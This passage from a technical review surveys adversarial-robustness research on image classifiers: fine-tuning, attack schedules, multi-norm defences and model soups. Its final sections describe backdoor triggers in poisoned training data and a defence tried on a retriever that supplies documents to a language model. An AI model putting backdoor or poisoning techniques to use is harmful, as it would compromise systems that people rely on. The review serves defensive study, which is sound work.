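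*CARTL* (2021) transfers one adversarially trained wide ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, fine-tuning the last k layers of each and attacking the results with 100 steps of PGD. Retraining the last few layers raised both clean and robust accuracy. As k grew further, clean accuracy kept rising, but robust accuracy soon fell to nearly zero.

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a similar experiment by Shafahi and colleagues. Robustness held up when they retrained only the head and the normalisation layers, but fell sharply when they retrained more. Freezing layers therefore protects robustness but limits how well the network can learn the new task. Shafahi and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by retraining the whole network with a penalty for forgetting what the robust network had learned,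 which preserved its robustness without new adversarial training.

### How quickly does robustness fade?

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements over time. It starts from an ordinary vision transformer, so its results show how clean fine-tuning affects the little robustness such a model has, not how fast it destroys robustness from adversarial training. On Caltech256, a set of photographs of 257 kinds of object, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Some of the early rise in robust accuracy must come from the new head, since a model that can't yet classify clean images can't classify attacked ones either. The attack used a reasonable 15 steps of PGD, but a bound of only 1/255.

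Li and colleagues compared seven ways of fine-tuning by the area under the curve of each one's best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Training only the bias terms (BitFit) did best on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21, compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for training the head alone. On Caltech256, a compact kind of adapter called Compacter scored 0.34 and BitFit 0.33. Full fine-tuning scored 0.26, more than LoRA at 0.23 and ordinary adapters at 0.21, so training fewer weights doesn't reliably help. In the abstract, Compacter's lead over the average on Caltech256 is 57.5%, but in the detailed results it is 24%, and the 57.5% figure is for a dataset of dog breeds.

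Their theoretical explanation has a mistake. They model fine-tuning as changing k of the d weights of a linear classifier, and conclude that changing more weights lets the classifier rely on more of the weakly predictive features, which are easier to attack. But in their model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which leaves a linear classifier's predictions the same and so can't make it more vulnerable. Their derivation counts the noise in each feature twice, as if the two copies were independent.

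*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) compares three ordinary ImageNet models after 60 passes of fine-tuning on clean images. It reports the lowest and highest accuracy under each attack as ε ranged from 0.001 to 0.5. The table gives the percentages for PGD.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
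| ResNet50 | 92.4 | 23.2–49.4 | 99.5 | 31.9–59.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4 | 17.6–48.7 | 99.7 | 21.2–69.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 14.4–41.7 | 99.5 | 69.6–91.1 |

John and Behmanush conclude that ResNet50 is the most robust on CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 on MNIST. The attacks were too weak to support this. If ε is the usual limit per pixel, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of grey, and no ten-class model could then score much above 10%. MobileNetV2's accuracy on MNIST never fell below 69% under PGD, yet it fell to 10% under the single-step FGSM attack. A working PGD attack should do at least as much damage. Some of DenseNet's results under random noise also match its FGSM results to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

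### Robust Critical Fine-Tuning

Some layers of a robust network may tolerate clean fine-tuning better than others. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, look for the layer that matters least to robustness and fine-tune only that one. Their method, RiFT, aims to recover clean accuracy on the original task, so it doesn't test transfer to a new one. It has three steps:

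1. **Score each layer.** Find the change to the layer's weights that most increases the robust loss R, and record the increase:

   criticality of layer i = max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖ of R(θ + Δ) − R(θ),

   where Δ changes only the weights θᵢ of layer i.
2. **Fine-tune the layer with the lowest score** on clean images for ten passes, leaving the others frozen.
3. **Interpolate back.** Blend the two sets of weights as (1 − α)θ_robust + αθ_tuned, and choose the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The best α is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

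The scores vary widely between layers. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to a single layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points for one layer and by 53 points, to almost zero, for another. The next table shows the effect of fine-tuning different parts of this network. Robust accuracy is measured against ten steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255.

| Part fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
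|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 |
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 52.75 |
| All layers | 83.56 | 52.66 |

Fine-tuning every layer reduced robustness by only one point, far less than in the tests on new tasks. Much of the difference is probably due to using the same images and a low learning rate. Fine-tuning only the right layer avoided that loss, but the comparison seems to favour RiFT. An α close enough to 0 always satisfies the 0.1-point rule, so Zhu and colleagues can't have applied it to the other three fine-tuned models. Interpolating those models back might have recovered some of their robustness too.

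Across three datasets and three networks, RiFT raised clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Zhu and colleagues selected both the robust and the fine-tuned weights by accuracy on the test images, which may have slightly inflated the gains.

The RiFT paper also proves that the robust loss can rise by no more than the criticality score. The proof assumes that the fine-tuned weights stay within the region over which the score takes its maximum, but RiFT doesn't enforce this. RiFT also only estimates the maximum, using ten steps of gradient ascent and a fixed set of attacked images, so the true limit may be higher than the computed score. The measured robust accuracy is therefore better evidence than the proof of whether robustness survives fine-tuning.

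### A robust model fine-tuned on attacked images

Users who want high robustness on a new task generally have to keep attacking the model while they fine-tune it, which is slow. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a kind of image classifier, on Caltech256. On one graphics card, 40 passes through the data took 2.3 hours with clean images and 13.5 hours with images attacked by seven-step PGD. Training only the head took 0.7 hours with clean images and 12 hours with attacked ones, so computing the attacks takes up most of the adversarial training time.

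FGSM is much faster than PGD. Each attack step needs a gradient, as does the training step, so seven-step PGD needs about eight gradients per batch and FGSM needs two. But training a network from scratch with FGSM often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. Zhao and Bagchi saw this in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch at ε = 8/255.

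It didn't happen when they fine-tuned robust models at ε = 4 or ε = 8. Across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning the Swin transformer, replacing PGD with FGSM lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at ε = 4 and 1.39 points at ε = 8. Clean accuracy rose by 0.35 and 1.21 points, respectively, and training took a quarter of the time. On a second transformer, robust accuracy fell by 1.85 points at ε = 8.

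With much larger attacks (ε = 16), full fine-tuning with FGSM still overfitted and ended 10 points less robust than with PGD. Training only the head remained stable even at ε = 32, perhaps because it can't change the robust features.

The choice of which weights to train matters more than the choice between FGSM and PGD. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for the Swin transformer after fine-tuning with PGD at ε = 8.

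| Weights trained | Caltech256 | Dog breeds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 / 50.2 | 65.3 / 24.5 | 91.5 / 60.1 |
| Head only | 85.8 / 53.4 | 88.0 / 34.2 | 85.5 / 35.2 |
| Biases and head | 83.5 / 57.4 | 86.2 / 37.2 | 90.0 / 52.7 |
| Adapters and head | 83.2 / 57.8 | 85.0 / 36.8 | 92.1 / 58.9 |

Freezing most of the network helped on dog breeds, many of which the model had already seen in ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny images look quite different from ImageNet's, training only the head lowered robustness by 25 points. Adapters did well on all three tasks.

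Full fine-tuning does badly on dog breeds partly because it starts with a random head. Early in training, this head causes large, arbitrary changes throughout the network, which can damage the robust features before the head has learned anything. In 2024, Andong Hua and colleagues proposed training the head alone on attacked images before training the whole network. In Zhao and Bagchi's test at ε = 8, this raised the clean accuracy of full fine-tuning from 65% to 86% and its robust accuracy from 24% to 37%.

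These robust accuracies come from ten-step PGD and are too high. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images each of dogs and flowers. On dog breeds at ε = 4, accuracy averaged over the four ways of fine-tuning with PGD was 61% against ten-step PGD and 50% against AutoAttack. For the head-only model, it fell from 69% to 53%. Under AutoAttack, FGSM and PGD training still differed by at most half a point on average. FGSM therefore looks like a good substitute for PGD at the usual attack sizes, although both methods give less robustness than the main results suggest.

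### An ordinary model fine-tuned on attacked images

Most pretrained models in public collections are not robust. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six of them on attacked images from five datasets and found that accuracy could be close to chance. With perturbations of up to 8/255, ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, had 1.6% clean accuracy on 100 types of aircraft, where guessing gives 1%. Even at 1/255, adversarial fine-tuning sometimes lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

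The failures follow a long delay before accuracy starts to rise, and models with longer delays end up worse. In ordinary fine-tuning, the rise begins in the first pass through the data. In fine-tuning with attacks of 4/255, it began after about 10 passes on Caltech256, 25 on car models and more than 30 on aircraft, out of 50 in total.

Suppose a feature equals +1 for one type of aircraft and −1 for another, and an attacker can shift it by 1 for each 1/255 of allowed change. At 4/255, the attacker can turn +1 into −3 and −1 into +3. Relying on the feature then increases the loss, so training discards it. At 0.5/255, the attacker can only turn +1 into +0.5. The feature still points to the right class, and training can keep it while making it less sensitive. If the sensitivity has fallen to 0.2 per 1/255 by the time the attack reaches 4/255, the attacker can shift the feature by at most 0.8,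 which is too little to flip its sign, so training can still keep it.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore raise the attack size gradually, which they call Epsilon-Scheduling. In pass t of 50, the bound is

- 0 if t < 12,
- ε·(t − 12)/25 if 12 ≤ t < 37,
- ε from t = 37 onwards.

With a target of 4/255, the bound in pass 22 is 1.6/255. The next table compares this schedule with a fixed attack size for ordinary and adversarially pretrained versions of ConvNeXt. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255.

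| Starting model | Attack size in training | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 | 83.3 / 61.5 |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 78.4 / 38.0 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 89.4 / 61.5 |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 85.2 / 67.1 |
| Robust | Scheduled | 80.2 / 49.7 | 88.4 / 63.9 | 87.9 / 66.9 |

The schedule fixes the ordinary model's failure on aircraft and brings its clean accuracy up to that of the robust model on all three tasks. The robust model still resists attacks better, by 24 points on aircraft when each model uses the schedule that suits it better. These results show that robust pretraining isn't essential, contrary to what earlier researchers had said, though a robust starting model is still preferable when one is available. For a robust model, the schedule raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, so a fixed attack size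 was the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about resisting attacks.

The schedule raised clean accuracy for all six ordinary models on all five datasets. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of 30 cases at 4/255 and in 27 of 30 at 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues also report "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all attack sizes from zero to the target, which improved in every case. This average includes clean accuracy, so it can rise while robustness to the full attack falls. For the Swin transformer on dog breeds at 4/255, expected robustness rose from 44% to 49% while robust accuracy fell from 27% to 24%.

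The attack bound has to increase gradually. When the Swin transformer trained on cars with no attack for 12 passes and then switched straight to the full 4/255, clean accuracy fell to 1.9% and never recovered. Raising the bound steadily over all 50 passes gave 82% clean and 40% robust accuracy, nearly as good as the standard schedule's 85% and 43%. Starting the increase at pass 5 and finishing at pass 25 gave 81% and 49%, so users who want more robustness can probably improve on the standard settings.

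Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the schedule leads training to a different minimum of the adversarial loss. Their loss curves fit this, since the scheduled run ends with a similar adversarial loss and a much lower clean loss. They didn't measure the loss between the two runs' end points in weight space, so we don't know whether a barrier separates them.

The attacks in this study were fairly strong. The main tests used ten steps of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. AutoAttack lowered the scheduled Swin models' robust accuracy on aircraft and cars by at most 1.2 points more than APGD did. Both methods used learning rates chosen for the fixed attack size, so the comparison doesn't unfairly favour the schedule.

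### One encoder for many tasks

Repeating adversarial fine-tuning for every new task takes a lot of compute. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) try to adversarially fine-tune an encoder once so that a user can apply it to many tasks. They consider an attacker who has the public version of the encoder but doesn't know the user's task.

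Their system, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that learned without labels by different methods, and ZePAD fine-tunes both on attacked images. The user trains the third on clean images only. Each encoder gets its own head for the task, and the system weights their answers by confidence. If an encoder gives its top class a probability m, its weight is proportional to

m·exp(3(m − 0.5)).

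An encoder with m = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.75, and two with m = 0.5 get 0.125 each. Lei and colleagues expect the clean encoder to be the most confident on clean images and the other two to be more confident on attacked images.

They fine-tuned once on CIFAR-10 and then trained only new heads for other tasks. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks bounded by 10/255, averaged over eleven versions of the system that protect encoders with different pretraining.

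| New task | Unprotected encoder | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 82.6 / 52.0 | 84.9 / 73.2 |
| Animals | 88.5 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4 / 13.1 | 77.1 / 59.5 |

ZePAD improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images in every task, but the attack was weak. The unprotected encoders, which had no adversarial training, still classified about half of the attacked STL-10 and animal images correctly. By comparison, a PGD attack with a smaller bound of 8/255 left ordinary CIFAR-10 networks below 6% accuracy in the tests of Bayesian networks. ZePAD's attacker prepares perturbations on the public encoder, without gradients from the user's finished system, so much of the protection may come from using encoders that the attacker didn't target. In one test on animal images, combining three encoders without adversarial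 fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 59%, and the full system reached 75%.

Lei and colleagues also report a "white-box" test, in which the attacker knows both public encoders but not the fine-tuned weights. A stronger attacker would use the gradient of the whole system and could focus on the encoder trained only on clean images. If that encoder gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the other two give the right class only 0.6, it gets 73% of the weight and the system misclassifies the image. The results support ZePAD against attacks prepared in advance on public encoders, but don't show whether the system as a whole is robust.

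### Vision-language encoders

CLIP can classify images for a new task without fine-tuning by comparing an image's features with those of a written description of each class. A single round of adversarial fine-tuning could therefore make its encoder robust on many tasks, if the robustness carries over to classes it wasn't fine-tuned on.

The first method of this kind, TeCoA (2023), attacks images from a labelled dataset and trains the image encoder to match them to the right class descriptions. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this tends to overfit to the training dataset, and a later method, FARE, reduces the problem by training without labels or the text encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that classification on a substitute dataset is too unlike CLIP's original training, so it weakens the encoder and limits how far the robustness transfers. It instead does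 the adversarial fine-tuning in the way CLIP was pretrained. The concern is plausible, because using a narrow set of clean images to remove a backdoor from CLIP also damaged its general abilities.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) guides its attacks with richer descriptions of each class, so that the attacked training images remain effective when the wording changes slightly. It reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy on new tasks.

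All of these methods protect the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder to resist small changes to the wording, which also made text-to-image generation and retrieval more robust. It trains the image and text encoders separately and doesn't test attacks that change the image and the text together.

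## Does robustness carry over to other attacks and other kinds of data?

A model that resists one kind of attack may still be weak against another. In *Exploring Diversified Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks via Robust Mode Connectivity*, Wang, Li and Liu adversarially trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. It classified 49% of test images correctly under that attack, but only 30% under an ℓ2 attack of length 1 and 17% under an ℓ1 attack of size 12. The ℓ1 size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. *Auto-ART* (2026) found the same weakness in ten models from RobustBench. Their accuracy averaged 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞, and ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to models trained against ℓ∞.

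With an ℓ1 bound of 12, an attacker can change 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1. Each change is about 32 times as large as an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every value by 8/255, which adds up to an ℓ1 size of about 96. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so training against one attack leaves out some of the changes the other can make.

Researchers who want protection against attacks in several norms usually measure union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. This is stricter than the lowest accuracy under any single attack. If an ℓ∞ attack makes the model misclassify half of the images and an ℓ1 attack makes it misclassify the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack but union accuracy is zero.

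### Averaging models trained against different norms

The most direct remedy is to train against several norms at once. The MAX method attacks each training image under every norm and trains on whichever attack gives the highest loss. But changing the balance between the norms later requires training again.

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, set the balance after training. They adversarially train one network against a single norm, such as ℓ∞, and fine-tune copies of it against the other norms. On CIFAR-10 the first stage takes 200 passes through the data and each fine-tuning run takes 10. They then average the weights of the resulting models, which gives what researchers call a model soup. For two models the soup is

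w·θ∞ + (1 − w)·θ∞→1,

where θ∞ is the original model and θ∞→1 is the copy fine-tuned against ℓ1. The formula also works outside the range from 0 to 1. If a particular weight is 0.8 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, it is 0.86 in the soup at w = 1.2, which takes it further away from the ℓ1 copy.

Lowering w from 1 to 0 gradually traded ℓ∞ robustness for ℓ1 robustness, with no sudden loss of accuracy in between. For more similar norms, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞, some soups were more robust than either specialised model. When Croce and colleagues mixed an ℓ∞ model with its ℓ2 copy, ℓ∞ robustness was highest at w = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and at a w above 1 on ImageNet.

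Soups did worse than joint training against all three norms together. The best of 21 mixtures on CIFAR-10 had a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for joint training with MAX. That mixture contained only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 models. Joint training also did better on the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 pair, while the two were about equal on the other pairs. Joint training is therefore the better choice when the attacks that matter are already known. Soups are more useful when the balance between attacks may change, because trying a new balance only requires averaging the models again and testing the result.

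### Searching a path for several norms

Wang and colleagues' robust mode connectivity uses a trained curve instead of a straight average. They first connected an ℓ∞-trained model and an ℓ2-trained one with a path trained on clean images. The models along it were accurate on clean images but weak against both attacks, much as Zhao and colleagues had found for other robust pairs. They then trained the path on images attacked with multi steepest descent (MSD), which at every step tries a move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The defender tests models along the path and keeps the one with the highest worst-case accuracy across the attacks.

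This version handles two norms at a time. In a longer paper, Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, extend it to three:

1. Train one model against each norm.
2. Train a path between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 models and another between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ models, and take a good model from each.
3. Train one of these further against ℓ2 and the other against ℓ∞.
4. Connect the two with a path trained against all three norms, and keep the best model on it.

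The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. "MSD" means training a single network on MSD attacks.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 35.6 | 34.4 |
| Path, trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 80.9 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 36.3 |
| MSD, trained on all three | 81.4 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 38.4 |
| Repeated paths, trained on all three | 81.8 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 46.2 | 41.5 |

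The two-norm path was also slightly better against ℓ1, which neither method had trained on. But the comparison gives the paths an advantage, because the three-norm version takes about 400 passes through the data in total, against 200 for MSD, though some of the runs can go in parallel. The attacks were PGD and MSD, which are weaker tests than AutoAttack. The published table also gives an ℓ∞-trained model a higher union accuracy than its own ℓ1 accuracy, which is impossible, so the union figures may contain other errors.

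The advantage was smaller in a later test under AutoAttack. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared an existing path method, ERMC, with MSD on CIFAR-100. Union accuracy was 15.9% for the path and 15.2% for MSD. The path was better against ℓ2 but seven points worse against ℓ1. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) had proposed training a path between an ℓ∞ model and an ℓ1 model in the hope that it would also cover the norms in between.

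Zhang and Wang suggest that keeping only one model wastes much of the path. On their path, ℓ1 robustness was highest near the ℓ1 end, ℓ∞ robustness near the ℓ∞ end, and ℓ2 robustness at two places in the middle. They therefore pick four models, one each for clean images and the three norms, and exclude any whose worst-norm accuracy is more than two points below the best on the path. The final network has four versions of its three most sensitive layers, one from each model, and a small router chooses which version to use for each image. After further training, union accuracy was 18.2%. Some of that gain may come from the extra weights and 50 extra passes of training.

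Other recent work changes the training instead. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy among the methods it compares at two sets of attack sizes. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks, including semantic ones, which alter properties such as colour instead of adding small noise. It starts from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model and fine-tunes it against one attack at a time. Training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to ℓp ones. Datta and Shadbolt's trigger-trained region had a similar weakness, doing well on small perturbations but badly on styles and rotations.

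### Changes of style, weather and texture

A model's inputs often change without an attacker, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives drawings or pictures taken in snow. Croce and colleagues tested soups on several variants of ImageNet with such changes. They mixed four vision transformers: an ℓ∞-robust model and three copies of it, fine-tuned against ℓ2 attacks, against ℓ1 attacks and on clean images. They tried 460 mixtures, with mixing weights between −0.4 and 1.4, and chose the best using about 1,000 labelled images from each variant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

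| Test images | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ adversarial training | One soup for all sets | Best soup for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6 | 76.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | 28.0 | 12.4 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and the like) | 47.9 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.4 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-C (snow, blur, compression and other corruptions) | 64.5 | 55.4 | 66.8 | 69.3 |
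| Conflict Stimuli (one object's shape with another's texture) | 30.5 | 59.5 | 38.5 | 67.0 |

Adversarial training on its own made the network better on drawings and images with misleading textures, but worse on difficult photographs and corrupted images. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore carries over to only some natural changes.

The best mixtures fit this pattern. The clean model had a weight of 0.8 or 1 in the mixtures for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, while the ℓ∞ model mattered most for drawings. For Conflict Stimuli, the clean model's weight was −0.4, the lowest allowed. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting the clean model reduces its reliance on texture. The best mixture also varied between corruptions. As pixelation got worse, weight moved from the clean model to the ℓ1 model, and with JPEG compression it moved to the ℓ∞ model.

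The separately chosen soups averaged 64.2% over eight test sets, the six above and two datasets closely related to ImageNet. AdvProp, which trains one network on clean and attacked images, averaged 60.1%. Most of this lead comes from Conflict Stimuli, where Croce and colleagues chose the soup on the same 1,280 images they used to test it. Without that set, the soups average 63.8% and AdvProp 63.2%. The soups were also chosen using labelled images from the new sets, which AdvProp did not have. A single soup used for all eight sets averaged slightly less than AdvProp.

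Soups can still be adapted with little data. In repeated trials, about 100 labelled images were enough to choose a good mixture. A more recent paper, *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), adjusts a single fine-tuned CLIP model and reports better accuracy on both the original kind of data and shifted data. Blending the adjusted model with the pretrained weights increased the gains.

### One network with a clean mode and a robust mode

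Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, train a clean and a robust classifier together and let them share nearly all their weights. If ψ stands for the shared weights and φ for the separate ones, the loss is

α·L(x; ψ, φ_clean) + (1 − α)·max over δ in S of L(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv).

Their network is a vision transformer with 86 million weights. It cuts an image into patches and processes a vector for each patch, plus a learned vector called the classification token. The two modes differ only in this token, so supporting both adds 768 weights. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Robust accuracy is measured under 40 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255.

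| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.6 | 0 |
| Attacked images only | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Both, all weights shared | 82.4 | 0 |
| Both, separate tokens: clean mode | 83.6 | 0 |
| Both, separate tokens: robust mode | 77.7 | 49.9 |

Switching a single vector turns a classifier with no robustness into one that withstands about half of the attacks. Without separate tokens, the network lost all its robustness during training. Rebuffi and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic overfitting, but say they have no theory for why such a small change prevents it. Raising the weight on attacked images slightly, to α = 0.4, increased robust accuracy to 52.2% and clean accuracy to 83.8%. Under a stronger set of attacks that includes AutoAttack, the robust mode had 49.6% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

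A user may not know which mode an image needs, so Rebuffi and colleagues also blend the tokens as β·φ_clean + (1 − β)·φ_adv. Raising β from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on ImageNet-A from 13% to 38% but reduced accuracy on Conflict Stimuli from 56% to 40%. The best β for paintings and cartoons was 0.5. At β = 0.9, the network averaged 61.2% over the same eight test sets, more than the single soup of four models. Without Conflict Stimuli, it averaged 64.3%, slightly more than the soups chosen separately for each set.

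Averaging the weights of separately trained clean and robust networks failed. With 90% of the robust network and 10% of the clean one, clean accuracy was 29% and robust accuracy was 9%. With equal shares, clean accuracy fell to 0.14%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The likely cause is a mismatch in neuron order, which also spoils other averages of separately trained networks.

The soups of Croce and colleagues suggest that the different training objectives of the clean and robust networks were not the obstacle. They made their clean ImageNet model by fine-tuning the robust one, and changing the proportions of the mixture smoothly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy. A shared starting point therefore seems to matter more than a shared objective. It isn't clear whether reordering the neurons would be enough to make two separately trained networks mix well. Zhao and colleagues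 found a barrier in robust loss between such networks even along a curve trained to connect them.

### Does adversarial training remove backdoors?

In Manoj and Blum's experiment, adversarial training on poisoned digits prevented the backdoor, but the trigger was small enough to lie within the attack bound. Weng and colleagues had reported in 2020 that adversarial training under an ℓp bound can instead strengthen a backdoor. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the result depends on how well the changes used in training match the trigger.

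The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. When the trigger was a small checkerboard patch, ℓ∞ adversarial training failed at the usual perturbation sizes, and the trigger still worked every time at 12/255. It stopped working at 16/255, but by then clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, removed the same backdoor and kept clean accuracy at 84%. For the Blended attack, whose trigger covers the whole image, a small ℓ∞ bound removed the backdoor, but spatial training left attack success at about 80%. Either kind of training easily removed the WaNet backdoor, whose trigger is a smooth warp of the image.

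A likely explanation is that the training attack must be able to disrupt the trigger. Changing the value of a black or white pixel by 12 of 255 steps leaves a checkerboard visible, but shifting the positions of its pixels distorts the pattern. An ℓ∞ attack that can't hide the patch can still weaken the image's ordinary features, which makes the patch a more reliable clue to the label by comparison. This could be why some adversarial training strengthens a backdoor.

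Random changes of the same kind were much less effective. Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The adversarial changes are spatial for the patch and ℓ∞ for the Blended attack.

| Changes made to the training images | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 / 100 | 94.5 / 98.5 |
| Random | 83.7 / 45.0 | 86.9 / 56.9 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 / 3.0 | 87.2 / 4.6 |

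Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack in training to cover both kinds of trigger. This reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% on CIFAR-100. It also lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100, and few users would accept a 20-point loss as a precaution. The method needs no clean data, but it has to be used during the original training.

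They also designed an adaptive attack, which succeeded less than 3% of the time against ℓ∞ training. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack succeeded at most 49% of the time even against ordinary training. They did not test it against the combined defence.

Later results are mixed. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports attack success rates of at most 5% after adversarial training, across several poisoning rates. Its figures at 5% poisoning match those of Manoj and Blum, so this appears to be the same experiment with more settings rather than an independent confirmation. Xu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 against their own backdoor, Grond. The models became considerably more robust to PGD, but the trigger worked as often as before. Grond's trigger is itself a small adversarial perturbation,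 so adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor even when the trigger closely resembles the attack used in training.

### Moving a defence to another domain

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tried BPO, a defence for image classifiers, on a retriever, a model that finds documents for a language model to read. BPO plants a backdoor and then removes it through training, as Iwahana and colleagues do in language models.

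BPO removed only the backdoor it had planted itself. The success rate of its own trigger rose to 100% and then fell to 0% after the second stage of training, but the attacker's trigger still did nearly as much damage as before. The system was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, and scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. Before the repair, it scored 57 on ordinary questions and 28 on triggered ones. Afterwards it scored 54 to 56 and 26 to 28, depending on the version of BPO. Longer training did not consistently improve the results. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, with or without pruning, also left a large gap between the two scores.

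A defender without the attacker's trigger could have tested only the planted backdoor, and would have concluded that the repair had worked. The method depends on the two backdoors sharing enough of the network that removing the planted one also removes the attacker's. That may be common in small image classifiers, but success on them doesn't show that it holds in a retriever, which ranks a large collection of documents instead of choosing among ten classes.

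This is one test of one method, and Xu and colleagues adapted BPO to retrieval themselves. They leave a better adaptation to future work, so the failure may come from their adaptation rather than from the idea behind BPO. Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on the kind of model they had designed it for, so their result doesn't have this uncertainty.

Results can also change between two small image benchmarks. Gao and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. This defence tries to identify poisoned images early in training and then unlearn them. The attacks differed mainly in how much of the data they poisoned.

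| Attack | Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch, 3 × 3 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 47.7 | 0.7 |

Testing the defence against only one attack or on only one dataset would have been misleading. On CIFAR-10, it appeared perfect against the label-consistent attack but useless against the patch, and on CIFAR-100 these results were reversed.
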